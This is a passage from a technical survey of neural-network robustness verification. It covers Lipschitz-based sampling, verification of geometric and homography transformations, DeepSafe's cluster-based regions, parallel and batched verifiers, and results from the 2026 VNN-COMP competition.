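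A quicker method multiplies limits layer by layer. Moving the inputs by δ changes the input of each ReLU by at most 2δ, and the two ReLUs together can then change the margin by at most 4δ. This gives L = 4, which is valid but higher than necessary, and the centre sample alone guarantees only that the margin is at least −0.6. More samples can compensate. If the square is divided into a 5 by 5 grid and the centre of each cell is sampled, no point is more than 0.08 from a sample, so the margin at any point is at most 0.32 below the margin at the nearest sample. The lowest sampled margin is 0.36, so these 25 samples prove that the margin is positive throughout the square.

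With five samples along each axis, a region with d inputs needs 5^d samples: 3,125 for five inputs, about 10 million for ten and about 10^14 for twenty. At a million network runs per second, ten inputs take ten seconds and twenty take three years. An MNIST digit would need 10^548 samples. Sampling finely only where the margin is low reduces these numbers, but in general they still grow exponentially with d.

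The alternative for large inputs is to use one sample and a network with a small Lipschitz constant. Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that this check takes milliseconds per input and that its code is small enough to verify formally. However, if the Lipschitz constant L is defined for L2 distance, an L∞ radius of r in d dimensions requires a margin above L·r·√d, which grows with the input dimension. Murray also shows that the slack in the method is not enough to cover the rounding errors of a real network. The soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the certifier also makes rounding errors.

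### Few free values behind a large image

Adding the same amount t to every pixel brightens or darkens an image, and the region of images this produces has only one free value, however many pixels there are. In the two-input example, this means x₁ = x₂ = t, with t between −0.4 and 0.4. The input to B is then always zero, and the margin is 1 − ReLU(2t). Intervals give the exact minimum of 0.2 without a split, whereas over the whole square they gave −0.6.

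To gain this advantage, a verifier needs a description of how the pixels change together. One way to supply it is to put a layer that turns t into an image in front of the network, and to verify the two together. In *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Duong, Le and colleagues (2026) build small subnetworks of this kind for coordinated changes to images, audio and healthcare data, so that existing verifiers can handle these changes.

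Camera movements are harder because a pixel's brightness is not linear in the camera's angle. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) covers views of flat objects such as traffic signs and runways. A homography relates two such views by mapping each pixel in the new view to the place in the original image that its brightness comes from. In one example, a pixel goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns sideways by up to 10 degrees.

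They sample this curve and fit straight lines below and above it. The fitted lines may cross the curve between samples, so the next step is to find the largest crossing. Let J be the size of the crossing at a given angle, and L a Lipschitz constant for J. Between two samples a and b that are a distance w apart, J is at most

(J(a) + J(b) + L·w)/2,

the height at which lines of slope L rising from the two samples meet. The algorithm splits any interval in which this ceiling exceeds the largest value found so far by more than a tolerance, and stops when none is left. Shifting the fitted line by the largest value plus the tolerance gives a sound bound. The constant comes from the derivative of the homography formula, so it is a proven limit. The derivation needs care where the formula's denominator can approach zero, because brightness may then jump.

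An ordinary verifier uses the finished lines to analyse the network. Durand and colleagues report speedups of up to 89% and bounds 7% tighter than those of earlier work. They also find that networks from the competition are systematically vulnerable to changes of viewpoint. Their guarantee assumes a flat scene, an unobstructed view and a known lens.

A specification can also ignore the link between pixels and enclose every possible view in a box, as the competition's MetaRoom questions do for indoor scenes. The camera has one free value, such as a movement of up to 0.00001 metres, but the specification sets separate limits for 5,376 pixel values. A proof still covers every camera position, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces. The boxes are manageable with movements this small, and Ladner and colleagues list three tools that settled 99 of the 100 questions.

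A generator, a network trained to produce images, can also link a few numbers to an image. In the competition's cGAN questions, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier analyses the two as a single network with five inputs and up to 68 million parameters. The best tools settled 20 of 21 questions. Such a proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, which may leave out much of what a real camera would record.

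### H²V and the estimated constant

With so few free values, sampling the whole network as a function of them becomes practical. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) do this for rotation, scaling and translation in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, using a tool called GeoRobust. For changes with one parameter, GeoRobust needed 244 network runs on average, including on ImageNet classifiers. Random sampling and an ordinary grid did about as well on these changes. When several transformations acted together, GeoRobust matched the grid and sometimes did better.

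Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, first reduce several parameters to one. Their method, H²V, uses a Hilbert curve, a continuous line that passes through every point of a square or a higher-dimensional cube. *Using Space-Filling Curves and Fractals to Reveal Spatial and Temporal Patterns* (2025) describes the construction in two dimensions. It starts with three joined segments in the shape of a Π. The next step divides the square into four, puts a smaller Π in each part, rotates some of them and joins the ends, and repeating this without end gives the curve. A single position t between 0 and 1 then stands for a combination of parameters, such as an angle and a scale, so the search can split intervals instead of boxes.

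Points that are close along the curve are also close in space, but this relation weakens as the number of parameters D grows. If the margin is Lipschitz in the parameters, then along the curve it satisfies

|m(s) − m(t)| ≤ H|s − t|^(1/D),

where H is called the Hölder constant. Given H, samples yield lower bounds much as before. The curve does not remove the exponential growth. Leaving aside constant factors, keeping neighbouring samples within a hundredth of the parameter range takes 100 samples for one parameter, 10,000 for two and 100 million for four. H²V refines its search as it goes, but it still depends on the number of parameters being small.

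Finding H is harder. Durand and colleagues need a constant only for pixel brightness, which has a formula, and they leave the network to a verifier. H²V samples the network's output directly, so it can handle much larger networks, but upper bounds on their constants computed layer by layer are usually far too high to be useful. H²V therefore estimates H from the samples and refines the estimate as the search proceeds. The slopes between samples never exceed the true constant but can fall far below it. Suppose the margin is 1 at eleven evenly spaced samples and drops to −1 in an interval of width 0.01 between two of them. The estimate of H is then zero, and the resulting lower bound of 1 on the margin is wrong.

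Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which H²V is provably sound. When these conditions hold, a positive result is a worst-case guarantee. Otherwise, the search may stop at a local minimum and miss a counterexample. Heuristics only reduce this risk, so Zhang and colleagues call the method validation. Outside the soundness conditions, a positive result is closest to a systematic search that found no counterexample. It is not a statistical guarantee, because it has no stated confidence level.

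Zhang and colleagues found that H²V gave no incorrect results on a large set of questions from the competition and from SoundnessBench, which contains planted counterexamples. They then applied it to geometric changes on ImageNet, using vision transformers and residual networks from ResNet34 to ResNet152, and to video classifiers on the Kinetics and UCF101 datasets. A longer clip has a larger input dimension, but rotating every frame by the same angle still involves only one parameter. The benchmark results are weaker evidence that H²V is correct on these networks, because there is seldom an exact answer to compare against.

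### Dimension as a predictor of difficulty

The competition results of Ladner and colleagues allow a rough test of whether input dimension alone determines difficulty. One entrant, SuperSimple, is deliberately basic. It tries an attack, then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. The fewer of the provable questions it can prove, the more of them require stronger methods.

| Questions | Inputs | Parameters | Proofs by the best tool | Proofs by SuperSimple |
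|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 203,000 | 59 | 14 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 54 |
| Drone stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 6 | 275 | 68 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 161 |
| Malware detection (MalBeWare) | about 4,000 | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 121 | 120 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | up to 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 |

SuperSimple proved almost everything at about 4,000 inputs but nothing for the drone network, which has six. It also proved nothing on ImageNet, which may be due as much to the size of the network as to loose bounds, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU. PyRAT, which ran with a GPU, proved 15 of the 18 ImageNet questions but none of the 68 about the drone. The ImageNet questions had an average time limit of 20 minutes, compared with about 27 seconds for the drone questions. The drone questions also cover whole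 rings of the drone's possible states rather than a small neighbourhood of one data point.

Having few inputs lowers the worst-case number of linear pieces. For ACAS Xu, which has six layers of 50 ReLUs, Froese and colleagues' upper bound is roughly 50^30, or 10^51. That is far below the 10^90 conceivable on/off patterns of the ReLUs, but still far too many pieces to list. The competition also includes 3-SAT puzzles encoded as networks with 2 to 100 inputs. Four tools settled all 100 puzzles, but of the 50 unsolvable ones, PyRAT proved only 39 and two other verifiers proved none.

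The Relusplitter questions hold the dimension fixed. Their designers take a network and a property from an earlier competition and rewrite the network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. For example, a unit that is always active and outputs z can become

c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z),

which equals z for any constant c. If c lies inside the range of z, both new ReLUs are unstable. The region, the function and the input dimension are all unchanged, but the verifier now has two more units on which it may have to split.

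## Verifying clusters of data points in parallel

Proving robustness in one region is of little use if a network will receive millions of different inputs. No useful classifier gives every pair of nearby inputs the same label, because the label has to change somewhere, and two inputs on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close. Designers therefore need to verify many separate regions, in each of which the label should stay the same. These are usually neighbourhoods of fixed radius around each test input. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the labelled data to decide where the regions lie and how large they are.

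### From labelled data to regions

DeepSafe uses k-means, a standard method for dividing data points into k clusters. K-means places k centres at random, assigns every data point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until no point changes cluster. It does not use labels, so a cluster may contain points with different labels. DeepSafe first runs k-means with k equal to the number of labels. It keeps every cluster whose points share one label and runs k-means again on each mixed cluster, with k equal to the number of labels in that cluster, until no mixed cluster remains.

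Suppose the data points lie on a line, with label P at 1, 2, 3 and 9 and label Q at 6 and 7. A run with k = 2 can produce {1, 2, 3} and {6, 7, 9}. The second cluster contains both labels, so another run splits it into {6, 7} and {9}. There are now three clusters for two labels, because P points lie on both sides of the Q points.

Each cluster's region contains every input within a distance r of the cluster's centroid (the mean of its points). Gopinath and colleagues set r to the average distance from the centroid to the points. Using the largest distance would cover the whole cluster, including its edge, where data are often sparse and the correct label may already have changed. In the example, {1, 2, 3} has its centroid at 2 and an average distance of 2/3, so its region runs from 1.33 to 2.67 and leaves out 1 and 3. The region for {6, 7} includes both points, and the region for {9} is only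 the point itself, so there is nothing around it to verify.

DeepSafe verifies the densest clusters first, on the assumption that a tightly packed group of identically labelled points is the best evidence that everything between them has the same label. It measures density as n/r, the number of points divided by the average distance, which is an odd measure in more than one dimension. With five inputs, a cluster of 1,000 points with r = 1 and a cluster of 100 points with r = 0.1 have the same n/r, although the smaller one has 10,000 times as many points per unit of volume. The ranking therefore favours clusters with many points, which may cover a large region.

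For a cluster with centroid c and label l, the verifier Reluplex takes each wrong label l′ in turn and looks for an input x with

‖x − c‖₁ ≤ r and score of l′ at x ≥ score of l at x.

(For ACAS Xu, where the label with the lowest score is chosen, the comparison is reversed.) If no such input exists for any wrong label, the network gives label l throughout the region. DeepSafe checks the wrong labels in order of their score at the centroid, starting with the runner-up, which is the most likely to have a counterexample. Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves that none exists.

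One query per wrong label also makes partial results possible. For example, a proof that a network never mistakes a green traffic light for a red one is useful even if the network sometimes mistakes green for yellow. Gopinath and colleagues use the term targeted robustness to mean that no input in the region receives one particular wrong label. The query tests a slightly stricter condition, that l′ never outscores l. If l′ does outscore l at some input, a third label may outscore both, so the input shows that the network is not fully robust in the region but doesn't show that it ever assigns l′.

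### Results on ACAS Xu and MNIST

Gopinath and colleagues had 2,662,704 labelled inputs for one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Clustering in the L2 norm gave 7,100 clusters with more than one point and 146 with a single point. They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours each.

| Outcome | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proved for all four wrong labels | 18 |
| Proved for some labels, timed out on the others | 9 |
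| Timed out on every label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |
| Not accounted for | 4 |

The outcomes in the 2017 preprint account for only 36 of the 40 clusters. The success rate would be 45% if the four missing clusters were all failures, and 50% if they were left out of the experiment. Neither figure applies to the other 7,060 clusters, because the 40 were not a random sample.

The network's developers said that a counterexample was likely to be a real error only if it had the same heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. Gopinath and colleagues therefore repeated the search in the six clusters with counterexamples, fixing these three values and varying only the distance and angle to the intruder. They searched once with the centroid's values and once with the cluster's most common combination. In two clusters, no counterexample remained.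 In the other four, Reluplex found cases such as a strong left turn where the cluster's label was a strong right. ACAS Xu experts accepted these as valid errors but judged them to be border cases of little practical importance.

The results on MNIST were much worse. Clustering the 60,000 training images, this time in the L1 norm, produced 4,524 clusters with more than one image and left 3,029 images on their own. Gopinath and colleagues tried the ten densest clusters, again for up to 12 hours each. Nine wrong labels per cluster made 90 queries, and 88 of them produced a counterexample, so none of the ten regions was robust against all labels. The two exceptions were the least likely label in each of the two densest clusters.

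The *DeepSafe* preprint reports proofs for 18 of more than 7,000 ACAS Xu clusters, and on MNIST the method mainly worked as a search for errors. The conference version (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2018) presents the method as a way to assess a network's overall robustness, but the ACAS Xu proofs cover too few clusters for that.

### How much of each cluster the proof covers

The ACAS Xu proofs also cover only part of each cluster. Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters using L2 distance, which Reluplex cannot express because it accepts only linear constraints. They therefore checked the L1 region of the same radius r, which lies inside the L2 region.

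Gopinath and colleagues justify this with an inequality that they state backwards. The L2 length of a change is never larger than its L1 length. For example, a step of 3 along one axis and 4 along another has length 5 in L2 and 7 in L1. Their conclusion is still right, because any input within L1 distance r of the centroid is also within L2 distance r. The region they checked therefore lies inside the cluster's region, and any counterexample found there is also a counterexample for the cluster. A proof applies only to the part they checked, as they acknowledge.

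That part is small. In five dimensions, the L1 region has volume (2r)⁵/5!, or about 0.27r⁵, and the L2 region has volume 8π²r⁵/15, or about 5.26r⁵. The proof covers about 5% of the volume. (In 784 dimensions, the same substitution would leave about one part in 10^1041, but the MNIST experiment used L1 for both steps.)

Using the average distance as the radius shrinks the region further. If a cluster's points filled a five-dimensional L2 sphere evenly, about 40% would lie within the average distance of the centre, and only about 2% would lie in the L1 region that Reluplex checked. Real clusters are not evenly filled and may be denser near the middle, but many of the points that justified a cluster probably still lie outside the region the proof covers.

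A verifier limited to linear constraints could cover the whole L2 region by checking an L1 region of radius √5·r, which contains it. But that region has 56 times the volume of the one Reluplex checked, and even on the smaller region Reluplex timed out on at least one label for 12 of the 40 clusters.

### Whether a cluster should have one label

A proof for a cluster shows that the network gives the same answer throughout a region. That answer is correct throughout the region only if every input there really has the cluster's label, which DeepSafe assumes. Every robustness proof makes a similar assumption about a neighbourhood, but the radius is usually so small that nobody would dispute it. A cluster's radius depends on the spacing of the data and can be large.

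The hypothesis can fail in two ways. If the true boundary between two labels runs through the region, a counterexample may be an input that the network classifies correctly and the cluster does not. The network and the cluster may also both be wrong. If the training data contain no examples of some unusual case, the network learns nothing about it, and no labelled point prevents a cluster from including it. Reluplex may then prove that the network gives the same wrong answer everywhere in that area. This second failure is worse because the proof gives nobody a reason to check the area again.

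Domain experts confirmed the 18 regions proved for ACAS Xu. ACAS X systems look up their advisories in tables of scores for a discrete set of encounter states. Between two neighbouring entries with different advisories, neither advisory is clearly wrong, which may be why the experts considered the valid counterexamples unimportant.

Correctness for a collision-avoidance controller can also be defined without clusters. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* classifies states by their possible outcomes. In a "critical" state, taking the right action ensures that the aircraft can safely avoid the intruder at the next step, even in the worst case. A verifier can check that the network chooses such an action, regardless of how nearby data points are labeled.

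Images have no such rule, and the cluster regions can be large. An L1 radius of 20, for instance, would allow 20 pixels to change from black to white, enough to draw a new stroke across a small digit. Gopinath and colleagues checked their MNIST counterexamples by eye, and they show images of a 1 that the network classifies as an 8, a 4 or a 3. Inspection works for counterexamples because each is a single image, but nobody can inspect every image in a region covered by a proof.

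### What more machines can do

Gopinath and colleagues give two reasons why clusters should make verification scale. The first is that each region is small, so more ReLUs keep a fixed state within it. The regions are small compared with the whole input space, but their size depends on the data, and the timeouts show that they were often too large for Reluplex to finish within 12 hours. The second reason is that the queries are independent, so the verifier can check every cluster, and every wrong label within a cluster, in parallel. For ACAS Xu, that means 28,400 separate queries.

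Each of the 7,100 clusters takes up to 12 hours to verify, so the whole job takes at most 85,200 machine-hours, or almost ten years on one machine. Split evenly among 1,000 machines, it takes at most about 85 hours. If each cluster has to stay on one machine, some machines get eight clusters and the job takes up to 96 hours. The speedup is almost proportional to the number of machines because they don't need to communicate.

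Extra machines shorten the total wait, but a cluster that times out after 12 hours on one machine still times out when 999 others are working on different clusters. Settling that cluster requires splitting its query across several machines.

Branch and bound can run in parallel, since different machines can take different cases. Each further split along every branch doubles the number of cases. A thousand machines can examine about 2^10 times as many cases as one machine in the same time, which allows about ten more splits. A million machines allow about twenty, which is few for a network with 300 ReLUs. If the time kept growing about tenfold with each doubling of the radius, as it did for Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a thousandfold increase in computing power would allow about three more doublings. These figures are optimistic. The cases differ greatly in difficulty, so some machines would finish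 early and wait unless others passed them work.

Current verifiers already use much of this parallelism on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that the library behind α,β-CROWN can compute bounds for up to hundreds of thousands of open cases in one pass. They address the problem of limited memory. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 gigabytes, and bound propagation needs further matrices.

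They adapted two techniques from training large models. In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores and computes with its own slice of every weight matrix and of the matrices that hold the bounds. Fully sharded data parallelism also stores the weights in slices, but it reassembles each layer's full matrix on every GPU just before use and discards it afterwards. All the experiments used two GPUs.

| Task | Peak memory on one GPU | Peak memory per GPU on two |
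|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, CROWN, one layer of 262,144 units | 26,826 MB | 13,513 MB |
| Full sharding, CROWN, 8 layers of width 4,096 | 16,726 MB | 10,232 MB |
| Full sharding, branch and bound, small MNIST network | 1,537 MB | 1,541 MB |

Tensor parallelism almost halves the memory, but it can make the bounds too loose to be useful. To avoid constant communication between the GPUs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin use plain intervals for some of the inner layers. The bounds hardly changed on the shallowest MNIST network they tested, but they moved by about 4 to 6 on a deeper one and by more than 700 on the deepest. The bounds are still sound, but a lower limit on the margin that is 700 too low is too loose to prove robustness. Full sharding performs the same arithmetic as a single GPU, so it gives identical bounds.

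The saving disappears in the last row of the table, which matters most for exact verification, because the network's weights take up only 1.5 MB, whereas the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN take up about 1.5 GB. The verifier stores a separate slope for each ReLU in each open case. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin cut the number of cases per batch from 4,096 to 512, peak memory on one GPU fell from 1,537 to 212 MB. Dividing the cases, so that each GPU stores only the slopes for its own share, therefore looks more promising than dividing the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin list sharding the slopes and, for speed, splitting the input region across GPUs as future work.

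Vorobyov and Ilyushin found no evidence of a speedup from full sharding. Early runs seemed to show a 27-fold advantage, but the single-GPU and two-GPU modes had processed different workloads. The advantage disappeared when they made both modes examine the same number of cases.

### Sharing work between neighbourhoods

Independent queries are easy to distribute, but they may repeat much of the same calculation. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a sound and complete verifier that reduces this repetition. It takes a set of neighbourhoods with the same L∞ radius and tries to prove several of them robust at once.

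BaVerLy verifies several neighbourhoods together by passing each one separately through the first layers and joining them at a later layer, where inputs with the same label tend to be closer together. Drawing one box around the neighbourhoods at the input works badly. Even the two most similar MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in some pixel, far more than the usual radius, so the box would contain many images that belong to neither neighbourhood.

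The two-input network from the earlier sections shows why this helps. Its margin is 1 − A − B, where A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Take the neighbourhoods of radius 0.1 around (0.2, 0) and (−1, 1). The smallest box that contains both also contains (0.3, 1.1), where the margin is −0.4, but this counterexample is spurious because the point is in neither neighbourhood. After the ReLUs, the neighbourhood of (0.2, 0) has A and B between 0 and 0.4, while that of (−1, 1) has A between 0 and 0.2 and B equal to zero. The second set of values lies within the limits of the first, so a single calculation proves both neighbourhoods robust: the margin is at least 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2.

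BaVerLy chooses neighbourhoods to join by comparing which units are active at their centres. It encodes the rest of the network as a mixed-integer program, as Tjeng and colleagues did for single neighbourhoods. If the joint proof succeeds, every neighbourhood in the batch is robust. If it fails, the solver identifies one neighbourhood that may not be robust. BaVerLy analyses that one separately and continues with the others, reusing earlier results in both cases. The method is sound because the joined region contains everything that each neighbourhood can produce at the layer where they are joined, and complete because BaVerLy can still analyse any neighbourhood separately and exactly.

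Larger batches save more time when they succeed, but joining dissimilar neighbourhoods creates more unstable units and can make the search slower than separate proofs. BaVerLy therefore adjusts the batch size as it runs, trying different sizes and increasingly using those that have saved time.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the neighbourhoods one by one. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast, cutting the total time from 24 hours to 6. Unlike adding machines, this saves electricity as well as time, and different batches can still run on different machines. It helps only modestly with harder questions, though, because a fourfold speedup allows just two more binary splits in the same time.

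Fischer and colleagues introduced shared certificates in 2022 to reuse proofs on later inputs. As Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen describe it, the method first verifies neighbourhoods around a large set of training inputs, often several thousand. It generalises the sets of values these neighbourhoods produce at intermediate layers into larger sets, called templates, and an exact verifier proves that each template leads to a single label. When a new neighbourhood arrives, the verifier propagates it layer by layer and stops once its values fit inside a template. In the example above, the limits 0 to 0.4 for A and B could serve as a template, and any later neighbourhood whose values stay within them would need no further work.

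The preparation takes hours, so it saves time overall only if many new neighbourhoods follow and enough of them resemble the old ones. The method also works only with incomplete verification, so it may return "unknown" for a neighbourhood that fits no template, even if the network is robust there. BaVerLy is the better choice when all the inputs are known in advance and each neighbourhood needs a definite answer, while shared certificates are better when new inputs keep arriving.

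### Searching for the largest region

A designer needs fewer regions if each one is larger. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) fixes a centre c and finds the largest radius at which a proof holds, instead of checking a radius chosen in advance. It minimises ‖x − c‖ over all inputs x that violate the property. The solution is the nearest counterexample, so every input closer to c satisfies the property.

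LEVIS-α then finds counterexamples in several directions, moves the centre to the average of these boundary points, and repeats until the radius stops changing. The final region touches the boundary of the safe area in at least two places. In the two-input network, the largest L∞ radius is 0.5 around (0, 0) but 1 around (−1, 0). LEVIS-β collects many such regions, aiming to cover the whole safe area.

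To speed up the search, Chehade and colleagues replace most of the on/off switches in the program with continuous constraints. The preprint reports a reduction in running time of up to sixfold, and the abstract of the conference version (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 17-fold. The faster method is guaranteed to find the nearest counterexample only under certain conditions, though its error stayed within 0.004 in their experiments. If it misses the nearest counterexample and returns one further away, the supposedly verified region contains the one it missed. A user who needs a worst-case guarantee should therefore run an exact verifier on the final region.

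The correct label is also harder to determine for a large region. DeepSafe keeps each region close to labelled data, whereas LEVIS moves the centre according to the network's behaviour. For predicting power-grid flows, one of LEVIS's applications, engineers may be able to specify acceptable outputs from physical knowledge. For images, the centre may move to a point that resembles no digit, and a proof that the network classifies every point around it as "3" has little value.

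### How many new inputs fall inside

Coverage, the share of new inputs that fall inside at least one proved region, measures how often the proofs apply in use, which the number of regions does not. Estimating it requires fresh inputs from the source the network will face. The ordinary test set is unsuitable for DeepSafe because Gopinath and colleagues include it in the clustering. An input is covered if its distance to the centroid of any proved region, in the norm the verifier used, is within that region's radius. If 30 out of 1,000 fresh inputs are covered, the estimate is 3%, with a confidence interval around it. If none are, coverage is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

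The same inputs can test the assumption that each cluster has one label. Inside a proved region the network always gives the cluster's label, so if a fresh input there has a different true label, the network has misclassified it, and the input is evidence against the assumption. Many fresh inputs with matching labels support the assumption, at least for the kind of inputs that the source produces.

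A cluster with more than one point contains 375 labelled inputs on average, so the 18 clusters in the ACAS Xu proofs would contain roughly 0.25% of the data if they were of average size. The real share is probably larger, because the ranking favours populous clusters. But most of those inputs may lie outside the L1 regions that Reluplex checked. If the points filled each cluster evenly, proofs for all 7,100 clusters would cover only about 2% of the data. More machines would not raise this figure, but a verifier that handles L2 distances might.

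When a network has few inputs, a designer can divide the entire input space into boxes instead of using clusters. Coverage then depends only on how many boxes the verifier can prove. Images have far too many inputs for this.

Proofs around existing images cover few new ones, because a new image must be close to an old one in every pixel. Suppose each value of a new input has a 99% chance of lying within the radius of the corresponding value at some centre, independently of the others. An input with five values then lies in that neighbourhood 95% of the time, while one with 784 values does so about once in 2,600 attempts. Real pixels are not independent, but the distances that Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured also suggest that coverage is low. No two MNIST test images are closer than 0.33 in L∞, so proofs at radius 0.1 around all 10,000 of them would each cover only the test image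 at its centre.

Larger regions would contain more new digits, but also more counterexamples. DeepSafe's MNIST regions were large enough to include some of the images in each cluster, but all ten contained counterexamples, so no image lay in a fully proved region. Gopinath and colleagues suggest clustering at a more abstract layer, where fewer and more relevant values describe each input. New images would probably fall into such clusters more often. However, a distance in an inner layer doesn't correspond to a fixed limit on pixel changes, so the proof would no longer show how far an attacker could alter an image without changing its label.

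## What exact verifiers solve in competition

Most of the measurements so far come from researchers who tested their own methods on questions they chose. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has run rival verifiers on the same questions every year since 2020. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and Ladner and colleagues report the results on 3,618 questions in 30 benchmarks.

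### How the contest works

A question (an "instance" in the rules) consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related questions, such as the robustness of one classifier around 100 images. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total at most six hours. The 186 ACAS Xu questions, for example, get 116 seconds each.

The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon servers. Each team picks one of three machines that cost the same: one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, one with 32 and a 24-gigabyte GPU, or one with 8 and a 16-gigabyte GPU. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools ran on the 32-processor machine. The results therefore show what one such machine can do in minutes, and a large cluster running for a week might do better.

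A wrong verdict loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns, so guessing raises a tool's score on average only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. In 2026, the penalties moved NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, from third place to fourth. It correctly settled 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classification questions, but 86 penalties pushed its total for that benchmark below zero, which is scored as zero. Without them, it would have gained 89.2 points and finished 1.1 points ahead of PyRAT, which came third.

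Tools lose points both for false proofs and for reporting a refutation without a valid counterexample. Agate, a new entrant, collected 955 penalties and came last. Its developer attributes this partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples the tool had found. False proofs are harder to catch because the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so a wrong "proved" loses points only if another tool produces a counterexample.

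The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark of 12 questions counts as much as one of 1,080. A tool can also score 100 while leaving many questions unsettled, as the top tool did on one set of hard image questions, where it settled 38 of 60.

### From 5 inputs to 1.2 million

α,β-CROWN won both of the contest's tracks. In the main one, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 refutations. The table gives its results on six benchmarks that cover the whole range of input sizes. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the previous year's contest, which offered the same machines and awarded the same points. The last column gives α,β-CROWN's total in that contest.

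| Benchmark | Effective input dimension | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved | Solved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 | 175 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 125 of 200 |
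| VGG16 on ImageNet | up to 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 of 18 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 refuted |

The ACAS Xu benchmark no longer separates the best tools, since three of them now settle all 186 of its questions within the time limit. Its properties once took from seconds to days to verify, and some runs never finished. Now α,β-CROWN often needs only about two seconds for a proof. The colour-image benchmarks are still hard. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 object classes, every tool failed on the same 22 of the 200 questions.

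The Collins benchmark has by far the largest input dimension, but all six of its questions have counterexamples, so there was nothing to prove. Four tools found counterexamples for all six. This is good evidence that a search for counterexamples can work with more than a million inputs, but it doesn't show whether proofs can work at that size.

Five of the six totals are within two of their 2025 values, but the CIFAR-100 total rose from 129 to 160. A fresh draw of images would seldom cause so large a change. Better algorithms are probably not the whole explanation either, because the same tool gained only two on TinyImageNet, which has similar networks and a similar selection of questions. The contest is not designed for comparing results between years, though Ladner and colleagues list benchmarks for tracking yearly progress as an idea for the future.

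On the vision transformers, α,β-CROWN gave proofs for 123 of the 200 questions and left 77 open. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200, taking between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds for each, but on CIFAR-100 it gave only 35 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 127. The transformer benchmark's proposers had removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify, so it would be surprising if all the rest could be proved in about a second. They had also removed images on which a strong attack succeeded, which leaves few known counterexamples to expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but α,β-CROWN's 123 are safer to rely on.

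### How the choice of questions affects the scores

The proposers filtered the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet questions similarly. They drew images at random, removed those that plain CROWN could verify, and kept a small proportion with known counterexamples, about 18% for CIFAR-100. The 127 proofs out of 200 are therefore a success rate on hard questions, not the networks' certified accuracy, which would also count the easy images.

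One benchmark shows how much the selection of questions affects the results. In the 1,000-second runs described earlier, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of 60,000 questions across six networks. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who proposed the benchmark, picked 60 of those questions for the contest, including 18 that had timed out and another 18 that had taken more than 100 seconds. With an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, or 63%. The verifier and the networks were the same, so a reader who saw only the contest result would greatly underestimate how often verification succeeds on an ordinary test image.

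The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, including CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, so they chose both the filter and the time limit for questions on which their own tool competed. This doesn't seem to have helped them much on the two ResNet benchmarks, since the runner-up came within two questions of their total on CIFAR-100 and beat it by one on TinyImageNet. Teams may also tune their settings for each benchmark, so someone who runs a downloaded verifier on a new network may get worse results than the contest suggests. The organisers want to reduce such tuning in future.

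Radius and training affect the results as much as selection does. The transformer questions and Kaulen's TinyImageNet questions allow each pixel value to change by only 1/255. The two TinyImageNet networks also had certified training. They classify about 41% and 42% of unaltered images correctly, and about 28% of images are both classified correctly and proved robust. The CIFAR-100 networks were also trained using CROWN's bounds, which makes them easier to verify.

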